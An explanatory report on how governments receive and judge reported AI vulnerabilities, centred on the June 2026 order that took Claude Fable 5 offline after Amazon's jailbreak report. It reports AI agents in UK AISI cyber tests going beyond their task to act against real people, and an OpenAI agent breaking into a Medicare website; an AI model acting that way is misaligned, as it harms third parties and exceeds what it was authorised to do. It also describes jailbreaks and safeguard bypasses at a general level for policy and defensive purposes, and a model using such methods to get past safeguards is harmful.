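# Technical expertise in government responses to reported AI security vulnerabilities

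## What an AI vulnerability report says, and which offices act on it

An AI vulnerability report is a claim, made to a developer or a government, that someone can make an AI system cause or assist harm. Company security teams, government testers, academics and private individuals make such reports. In government, these reports often go to ministers, political appointees and senior administrators who have no training in computer security or machine learning. These officials must decide whether the claim is true, how serious it is and what to do about it, and they may not have technical staff who can test it.

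The subject of AI vulnerability reports reached the top of the US government in June 2026, when one report led to the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. Anthropic, the US company that developed the model, was involved in the affair, so its account is not independent. Press coverage and official statements about such cases use "vulnerability" for several different problems, each of which needs a different person to fix it.

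### Four kinds of report

AI models can find flaws in ordinary software. The Government of Alberta, for example, has used Claude models since 2025 to search its own systems for vulnerabilities and fix them, according to a notice on the page of Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These flaws are in the software rather than the model, so whoever maintains the software has to write the patch.

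A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures (refusal training, filters, monitoring) that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Some sources call this a "bypass". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an early example that users called "Do Anything Now", which made the first version of ChatGPT answer questions on hacking or chemical weapons that it otherwise refused. When a report describes a jailbreak, the model's developer has to act.

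Vulnerabilities can also be in the product around the model. Developers put models inside applications that browse the web and work within a user's accounts, and those applications have bugs. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, found two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, these bugs let an attacker take remote control of a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

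In another kind of incident, an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, reaches people or systthat nobody authorised it to touch. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed one in August 2026. Its testers had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. UK AISI was operating the agents, so it was responsible for the remedy. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its control of internet access before resuming most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

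One report can describe more than one kind of vulnerability. According to Anthropic, the Amazon report behind the June order described how Amazon's researchers had jailbroken Fable 5 and used the jailbreak to get a list of vulnerabilities in ordinary software from the model. An official who hears that "the model found vulnerabilities" may well call different people from one who hears that "the model has a vulnerability."

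### Dual use

Much of computer security is dual use, meaning the same request can serve a defender or an attacker. A hospital's engineer who wants to fix a program's weaknesses and a criminal who wants to exploit them can use the same words to ask a model to find them. Security professionals also break into systems with the owner's permission and write proofs of concept, which are code showing that a flaw can be exploited. Defenders run a proof of concept to confirm that a patch works, while attackers use it as a starting point.

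After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic published the lines it tries to draw through this territory.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
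| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, though the filters still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow it |

Whether a request in the high-risk row is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the text of the request rarely makes either clear. Defenders also regularly practise some of the techniques in the prohibited row, but Anthropic blocks those techniques because attackers gain much more from them than defenders do.

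Anthropic lets its models find some vulnerabilities because it believes defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same knowledge. It notes that the US government has long held the same view about publishing newly discovered flaws. It also concedes that attackers sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or patches, so it blocks the automatic writing of exploits. This is a practical concern with the most capable models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI's own assessment, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing and combined them into a working attack through a web browser.

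These categories are Anthropic's own, published weeks after a dispute in which the company had argued that the behaviour at issue was routine defence. Another developer could draw the boundaries elsewhere. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for judging the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. Its report *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists that gap among the difficulties defenders face.

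### The safety margin

Developers enforce such lines partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Classifiers can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. A developer that wants to miss very few harmful requests therefore sets the filter to block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin.

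At launch, Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards to a small number of vetted partners. The filters are the main barrier keeping the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability. Anthropic expected the margin to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. When the filter triggers on a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

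A report that someone got past the filter is less serious if the request lay inside the margin, because the person then obtained something that the developer thought probably harmless and blocked out of caution. Anthropic places every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to the end of June 2026 in this minor class. That may be right, but the classification depends on what the model actually produced, and the developer has an interest in the outcome. An official needs to see the output or have someone qualified to judge it do so.

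Anthropic has also since changed which requests its models block. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor it released on 1 September, states that the new model will search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, and that its filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, although the safety margin remains wide. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company also changed Fable 5's biology filter to block far fewer benign questions. An answer that counts as evidence of a breach one month can therefore be allowed a few months later, even though its danger has not changed.

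### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak gets a model to give many kinds of help it is meant to refuse, while a narrow one works for only one or a few behaviours. A real attack usually takes several steps, so a person with a narrow jailbreak may get help with only one of them.

People use "universal" more loosely than that definition suggests. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains such as hacking and chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the word for a technique that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, which in its discussion of Fable 5 is cyberattack. An official who reads "universal" in a report should find out what range of requests the technique unblocked.

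Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, two researchers who test safeguards, are more concerned. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), they call limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains "still dangerous". Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks partly allows for this concern. It recognizes that a single output, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, can be serious enough to demand a response even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. Breadth is a fair first guide to danger, but the content of the output can outweigh it.

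### Why no current model is fully robust

Developers and outside testers agree that nobody has yet built a model that resists every jailbreak. CNAS attributes this to how machine learning works. A model learns which requests to refuse from examples, but no set of examples covers every possible wording, so the boundary between refusing and answering is only approximate. Better examples make the boundary more accurate but not exact. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes breaking the model's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

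The best public evidence on how difficult vulnerabilities are to find comes from UK AISI, which measures the time its own specialists need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports vulnerabilities in every system tested and a fortyfold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, the speaker attributed the improvement to targeted investment by companies rather than to more capable models, and warned that robustness varies a lot by subject and provider. The figure for one model on biological misuse, a narrow category, was five hours.

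The 2026 results show stronger defences and no immunity:

- In January, CNAS reports, Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, although testers still found narrower ones. In February UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
- In April its testers found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.
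- On Fable 5 they had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS takes this from Anthropic's model card and does not call the jailbreak universal. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

These are hours of work by a dedicated team, so an official cannot read them as the time a criminal would need. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, has tried to express the difficulty in money instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (Gleave runs FAR.AI)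 wrote that a universal jailbreak had drawn cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two statements are compatible, because a model that "held" in a test withstood only a certain amount of effort by certain people.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets past the model's refusals, and OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch those.

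Ordinary software always has flaws too, but they are usually easier to fix. A programmer finds and corrects the faulty lines, then ships an update that removes the bug for everyone who installs it. A jailbreak has no faulty line to correct, so the developer trains a filter on examples of the technique and hopes that the filter generalises. Anthropic did this for the technique in the Amazon report. The new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

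Experts disagree about how far this makes jailbreaks unfixable. Google has argued that fixing them takes long-term effort across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI lean the same way. *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that they think rewards for reporting bypasses could help, as they do for ordinary software. On this evidence, a government can reasonably expect a developer to fix a particular jailbreak quickly, but no current model would meet a demand for no jailbreaks at all.

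### The offices

Six government offices appear repeatedly in these cases. In the United States, the office that tests models and the office that can restrict their export are both part of the Commerce Department.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests AI models and their safeguards, often before release and with the developer's cooperation.
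- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls, the legal instrument behind the June 2026 order.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals intelligence and code-breaking agency. CNAS has proposed that it and CAISI jointly handle incoming jailbreak reports.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber defence agency, so flaws in the ordinary software that businesses and public services run fall within its field.
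- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cyber policy. Anthropic names it among the offices it dealt with over the executive order on AI of 2 June 2026.
- UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It informs governments about AI risks and helps developers strengthen their systems, as AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* sets out. It does not approve or ban models, a limit that Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* notes in contrasting it with a regulator.

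## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off on the night of Friday 12 June, after a Commerce Department order restricted who could use it. The model returned on 1 July. The order followed an unpublished report by Amazon's researchers. Most of what is publicly known about the decision comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic, who contradict each other on several points. Times below are US Eastern.

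### Before the release

Anthropic and the administration were already in court. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no US business had received before. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the fight deepened existing animosity towards Anthropic among the president's technology advisers.

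People disagree about whether the Pentagon dispute influenced the June order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still advises the administration, denied that it did in a post on X (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Hegseth's remark does not establish that the dispute influenced the order, but officials in his department had pushed for export controls some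 weeks earlier over a different matter.

That matter was access to Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in April and gave only to selected organisations so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software. Officials approved a list of 111 more recipients. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 others already had access. In *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review, two White House officials said that the company took days to name these organisations, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off. A person close to Anthropic said that the company had not withheld the firm's name. According to one of the officials, people at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA then wanted export controls, while others in the administration advised against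 such a drastic step.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to work out how to identify models needing extra scrutiny. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, before that process existed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources as saying that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order. Anthropic maintains that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. The difference matters to who was responsible for the release, because a lack of objection is not approval.

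Some technical staff in government may have known Fable 5's safeguards well by then. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among those who together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch. It does not name the US office or explain how much testing it did.

### Amazon's warning, 11 June

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a way past its safeguards, which they used to get help with software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call scheduled for another reason. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the response to Mythos because of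 the threat cyberattacks posed to the financial system.

Jassy spoke to Bessent by telephone the same day, and also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' leading models. Herrera and Nolan attribute this sequence to two sources familiar with Amazon. Bessent therefore first heard of the problem from another chief executive, as one example of a wider concern.

Amazon also shared its written report with officials that night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon's researchers were qualified to understand the finding, but neither the Axios article nor Herrera and Nolan's account in Fortune names a specialist who read the report for the government that evening.

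It is also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. Nolan cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Jassy may well have raised the subject unprompted on a call even if officials had earlier asked his company for its views.

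At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The government would have had much stronger evidence if five companies had each found such a workaround than if five executives had called because they were alarmed. Neither outlet names the five companies or describes their tests, and Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

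### Friday 12 June

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, responded to the calls by convening senior White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on Politico's reporting, lists the people who took part in at least some of the discussions. They were Bessent, Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, and three members of the White House staff: staff secretary Will Scharf, deputy chief of staff Richard Walters and policy aide Walker Barrett. The list includes nobody from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other senior staff spoke for the company.

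The two sides describe the hours before the order very differently.

| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the talks began | Officials spent hours from early Friday asking Anthropic to pull the model | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios |
| What officials asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Withdraw the model; officials gave no details of the threat | Nolan; Fox Business |
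| How Anthropic answered | Amodei said the risk was not serious and refused | The company never refused to fix anything | Albergotti; Fox Business |
| Whether Amodei was available | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes | Fox Business |
| Sending technical staff | Officials asked for them on Friday morning and they arrived on Sunday night | They met officials by video throughout the weekend before travelling | The Spokesman-Review |

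If the 1 p.m. call happened as Anthropic's source describes, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the government's letter arrived. Axios and Fortune also put the ultimatum before the letter, but The Decoder places the 90 minutes after it. Amodei and his colleagues kept arguing with officials after hearing that export controls were coming, and Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A senior White House official later described the controls as a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Both versions therefore include hours of argument, and call records would settle the dispute over whether any of it came before the deadline.

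Fixing the model or withdrawing it may also have been less of a real choice in practice. Nobody could have trained and tested an improved filter in 90 minutes, and Anthropic announced its own 18 days later, so a company that took the deadline literally could comply only by withdrawing the model. Officials might still have accepted an offer to start on a fix and keep the model offline in the meantime. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

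Officials and Anthropic also disagreed over the evidence. According to Politico, as relayed by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Amodei's arguments did not persuade officials because they felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The two statements are compatible, because officials had Amazon's report and Anthropic was describing what the government had passed on to it. Anthropic added that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis for the order. So its technical staff had seen the material by Friday night, though perhaps not when the first call came.

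According to the Post's sources, the officials decided to ask Trump to authorise export controls. Lutnick, who had played little part in the earlier debate over Mythos, had the formal authority to impose them. Anthropic received his letter at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. According to Anthropic, the letter did not specify the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline for everyone.

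### Whether the order was already in preparation

Sacks publicly attributed the order to the jailbreak and Amodei's refusal. But officials who spoke anonymously to the Post said they had been weighing export controls for weeks because of the Mythos list, and they saw Amazon's warning as the latest in a series of lapses. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Post, add that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks earlier, but the person close to Anthropic who spoke to the Post said the first threat came on Friday 12 June.

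Albergotti's source also said that a China-linked group was suspected of having gained access to Mythos. Nolan, summarising that story, wrote that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, which would have meant that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Albergotti's article, as updated on 13 June, reports only the suspected access, and says it was unclear which organisation was involved or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

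The scope of the order gives some support to the longer history. The organisations using Mythos 5 already had a model with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's filters was no reason to cut them off, though doubts about who they were would be. One of the officials the Post cited also said the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic had accounted for everyone with access to Mythos and strengthened the protections on Fable 5.

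Another possible explanation is that officials confused the two products, which share one underlying model. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos. Officials also faced heavy criticism for acting on one report, which gave them a motive to describe older and broader grounds. On the available evidence, officials had probably already discussed export controls because of the quarrel over access, and Amazon's report determined when they used them.

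### The administration's reasons

The administration's case starts with the credibility of its source. Sacks described the company that found the jailbreak, Amazon, as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it stood to lose money if the government shut down Anthropic's best product. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* points out that Amazon also competes in AI, which slightly weakens the argument for its credibility. Amazon could also have sincerely overrated what its researchers found.

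Anthropic's own warnings made the report more alarming. For months, the company had told governments and the public that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release, and had presented Fable 5's safeguards as the reason the public could safely use this one. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Senator Mark Warner also told a congressional hearing that month that the head of the NSA had informed him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during a test. But Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* cites an unnamed US official who said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The test involved the unrestricted model, not Fable 5's safeguards,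 but it helps explain why officials would treat any hole in those safeguards as urgent.

The officials' remaining complaint was that Anthropic would not take the model down while someone checked the claim. They had no means of testing a jailbreak in an afternoon, so they had to compare two possible mistakes. If they paused a safe model, customers would lose it for some days. If they left an unsafe one running, anyone with an account might use it to attack a bank or a hospital, and nobody could reverse that. Sacks argued that Anthropic had always said safety must come first but had this time put its consumer product ahead of safety. The blogger thezvi, though a fierce critic of the order, also held in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked.

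This is a good argument for a short pause, but a weaker one for an order that also covered Mythos 5 and stayed in force for more than two weeks after Anthropic's specialists met officials.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic objected that Friday night. It wrote that the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

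Anthropic also pointed to the design of its safeguards. Because it expected some jailbreaks to succeed, it had tried to limit the effect of narrow ones and make universal ones very expensive, and it monitored use so that it could shut down successful attacks. To support this monitoring, it had begun keeping customer data for 30 days, even though this hurt its relations with customers. Under that design, the developer fixes a narrow jailbreak while the model stays in service. Anthropic warned that if every company had to recall a model over one such finding, nearly all new releases would stop.

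An administration official responded to the last point by telling Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set and so did not count as national security threats. The government was therefore applying its standard only to models of that class, which at the time meant Anthropic's. Anthropic's stronger argument was that removing Fable 5 would protect nobody if weaker models already on sale could do what the jailbroken model had done. On 12 June, though, officials had only Anthropic's word that weaker models could do this, and the company had a commercial interest in the claim.

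Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted the power to rest on a statute, with a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had called for such a power, with protections against arbitrary decisions, in an essay published days before the letter arrived.

### The open letter

On Sunday 14 June security professionals published a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised it, and nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories argued that companies should use security research to improve products and that governments should not use it to ban them. Stamos told the Post, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." He also said that the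 order had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

Few of the signatories could have judged the Amazon report for themselves. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Axios reports that Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, and TechSpot reports that he had reviewed the underlying research. At most two outside experts are known to have seen the evidence, so the letter mainly shows what the profession thought of the principle.

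Moussouris had helped the Defense Department create its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report software flaws, and had sat on government advisory boards. She concluded that Amazon's researchers had asked the models for the kind of help that defenders routinely need, and that the government's response was disproportionate. Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, so administration officials had some reason to want another opinion. Instead, they called her a "radical Democrat", though her politics had no bearing on whether she had read the report correctly.

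### Talks and the return of the models

The first Washington meetings for which the press named technical participants came after the shutdown. Officials told Axios that Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, three senior members of Anthropic's technical staff, would meet the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Anthropic also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Axios did not name the people who would assess the specialists' explanations on the government's behalf, and it reported doubts about how much cybersecurity talent remained in the administration after recent White House departures.

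The talks reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts at the time said officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Sacks had asked for a patch for the reported jailbreak, which was more achievable. On Wednesday Trump and Amodei sat in the same room at the G7 summit in France. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

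The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, return first, but only to a set of US organisations it had accepted. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter against the reported technique and promised the government earlier access to future models, and CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

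An official told the Post in mid-June that the administration did not intend to act against other companies' products. By the time it lifted the controls, it had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

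## Getting the report to people who can judge it

Amazon's chief executive telephoned the US Treasury Secretary about the company's finding on Fable 5, and the Commerce Department issued its order the next day. Senior officials acted on Amazon's report, but no public account names a government specialist who had read it by then. Three months later, OpenAI told the Australian government by email that one of its agents had broken into a website for Medicare statistics. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and security staff knew about the break-in for about a week before the Prime Minister's office did.

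A report has to reach someone who can test it and someone with the authority to act, preferably on the same day and with the evidence attached. Most routes into government reliably reach only one of the two.

### Routes into government

The speeds for a call and for a disclosure programme come from the American and Australian cases. The speeds for a technical desk that handles jailbreaks and for a duty to notify are estimates, because the desk is only a proposal in the United States and Australia was still considering the duty in October 2026.

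| Route | Speed | Evidence that comes with the report | Who can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call from an executive to a minister | Hours | A spoken summary, sometimes with a written report later | The caller, and every official who repeats the message |
| Disclosure programme | Days | Technical detail, if the reporter supplies it | The reporter, who may be anonymous |
| Standing technical desk | Hours to days, if staff work at weekends | A transcript, and a result that the desk has reproduced | The desk's own agency, if it has a stake in the outcome |
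| Developer's duty to notify | Whatever deadline the law sets, counted from when the developer notices | The developer's own logs | The developer, which chooses what to include |

A chief executive's call gets a minister's attention because the minister knows the caller. But the chief executive has rarely run the test, and the message loses detail each time someone passes it on. One official told Axios in June that a company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, but Amazon's researchers had been testing the safeguards on Fable 5. An official who takes such a call can ask for the name and number of the person who did the testing.

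Disclosure programmes come from the software industry. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a patch and then publishes. Guidance led by CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, encourages organisations to be open about how they receive, evaluate and fix reported flaws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. These programmes put reports in front of technical people from the start, but the volume can be a problem. Open-source developers, many of them volunteers, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated bug reports were overwhelming them, and that some were startlingly accurate. Staff therefore cannot safely ignore these reports, and urgent ones have to wait with the rest.

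Under a duty to notify, the report comes from the developer, which has the best evidence because it can see its own logs and rerun its own model. Outside researchers often cannot do either. But the developer also has the strongest reason to downplay the incident, so a government that relies on these reports still needs staff who can question what the developer sends.

Whoever makes the report may gain or lose from the response. A competitor benefits if the government takes a rival's model off the market. An investor may prefer a quiet fix to a public recall, and a customer may want the model to stay in service because its own products depend on it. Amazon invested in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and competed with it, so it had competing interests. Such motives don't make a report false, but they matter most when there is little evidence, because an official who has only a phone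 call can judge only the caller. They matter much less once government staff have reproduced the result themselves.

### What a usable report contains

These reports have no common format yet. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended a workshop on AI incidents run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026, and the recommendations included common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. For now, an official with no technical training can ask for six things and quickly see whether any are missing.

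- The exact model and its settings: the version, the date, the product used to reach it, any connected tools, and which safeguards were on. Because Claude Opus 4.8 steps in when Fable 5's cybersecurity filter triggers, a careless tester could credit Fable 5 with an answer from the weaker model.
- The full transcript, with every prompt and every answer in order, including refusals. Excerpts can hide how much of the expertise came from the tester. The transcript of a working jailbreak also teaches the technique to anyone who reads it, so it should travel by a secure channel and go to few people.
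- The number of attempts, including failures. One technique might work half the time and another once in several hundred tries. Models can also answer the same prompt differently, so one failed rerun by government staff does not disprove a report.
- The output itself, meaning the code, list or instructions that the model produced. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the output in the Amazon report was dangerous, and a description of it could not have settled the question.
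- Who else knows. The reporter should state whether the developer has the details, whether anyone has published the technique and whether other people have found it independently. If one research team knows, officials probably have days to check. If the method is on a public forum, they may have hours.
- The reporter's interests, such as investments, rival products, contracts and past disputes with the developer, and who paid for the testing.

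Few reporters will have all six on the first day, and officials should not turn a report away because some are missing. They can ask about each missing item instead. A caller who doesn't have the transcript can usually name the colleague who does.

### The first hours

Whoever receives the report should record when it arrived and send it to a technical team and one named senior official at the same time. If only the technical team has it, ministers may learn of it late, as happened in Australia. If only the senior official has it, the government may act on an unchecked claim.

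The technical team then needs to talk to the developer's own security staff, who hold the logs and can often say within hours whether the reported behaviour is real. A reporter may have good reasons for asking officials to withhold some details, but officials should still describe the claim specifically enough for the developer's engineers to look for the behaviour. Anthropic complained in June that the government had given it no details of the threat.

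Officials also need to find out whether harm is continuing. If an AI agent has got into a system, shutting off one computer may not stop it, because agents work through several tools and connected services. The NIST workshop therefore identified a need for better ways to contain an agent by reducing its permissions and revoking its passwords and access keys. The developer should preserve its records at the same time, because it may be impossible to make the model repeat what it did.

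By the end of the day the senior official should have a short note, even if incomplete, that sets out the claim, what the technical team has confirmed, what it has not yet checked and when it will next report. A desk that works only office hours would have struggled with both the American and the Australian cases. Officials in Washington issued their order on a Friday evening, and Australian staff first opened OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon and began checking it on the Monday.

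### Executive Order 14409

The main US framework is Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), which President Trump signed ten days before the Fable 5 order. It directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

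Two parts of the order matter for reports, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* stresses that they operate separately. Section 3 directs agencies to use classified benchmarks to determine which models are "covered frontier models", and to negotiate early access to those models with developers. This access is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Agencies were still developing the framework when the summer's analyses appeared.

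Government staff who have tested a model before release could begin checking a report about it within minutes, because they already have working access, a record of the model's behaviour and the names of the developer's engineers. But National Law Review describes Section 3 only as a process for evaluating models before release, not as a place to send reports afterwards. A developer can also decline to take part, in which case the government may first see the model when the report arrives.

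Section 2(d) is closer to an intake system. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

### Gold Eagle

The White House launched this clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, about twelve days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with companies that volunteer. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found, and get patches to the organisations that need them. National Law Review expects it to emphasise financial institutions early on, given the Treasury's public statements.

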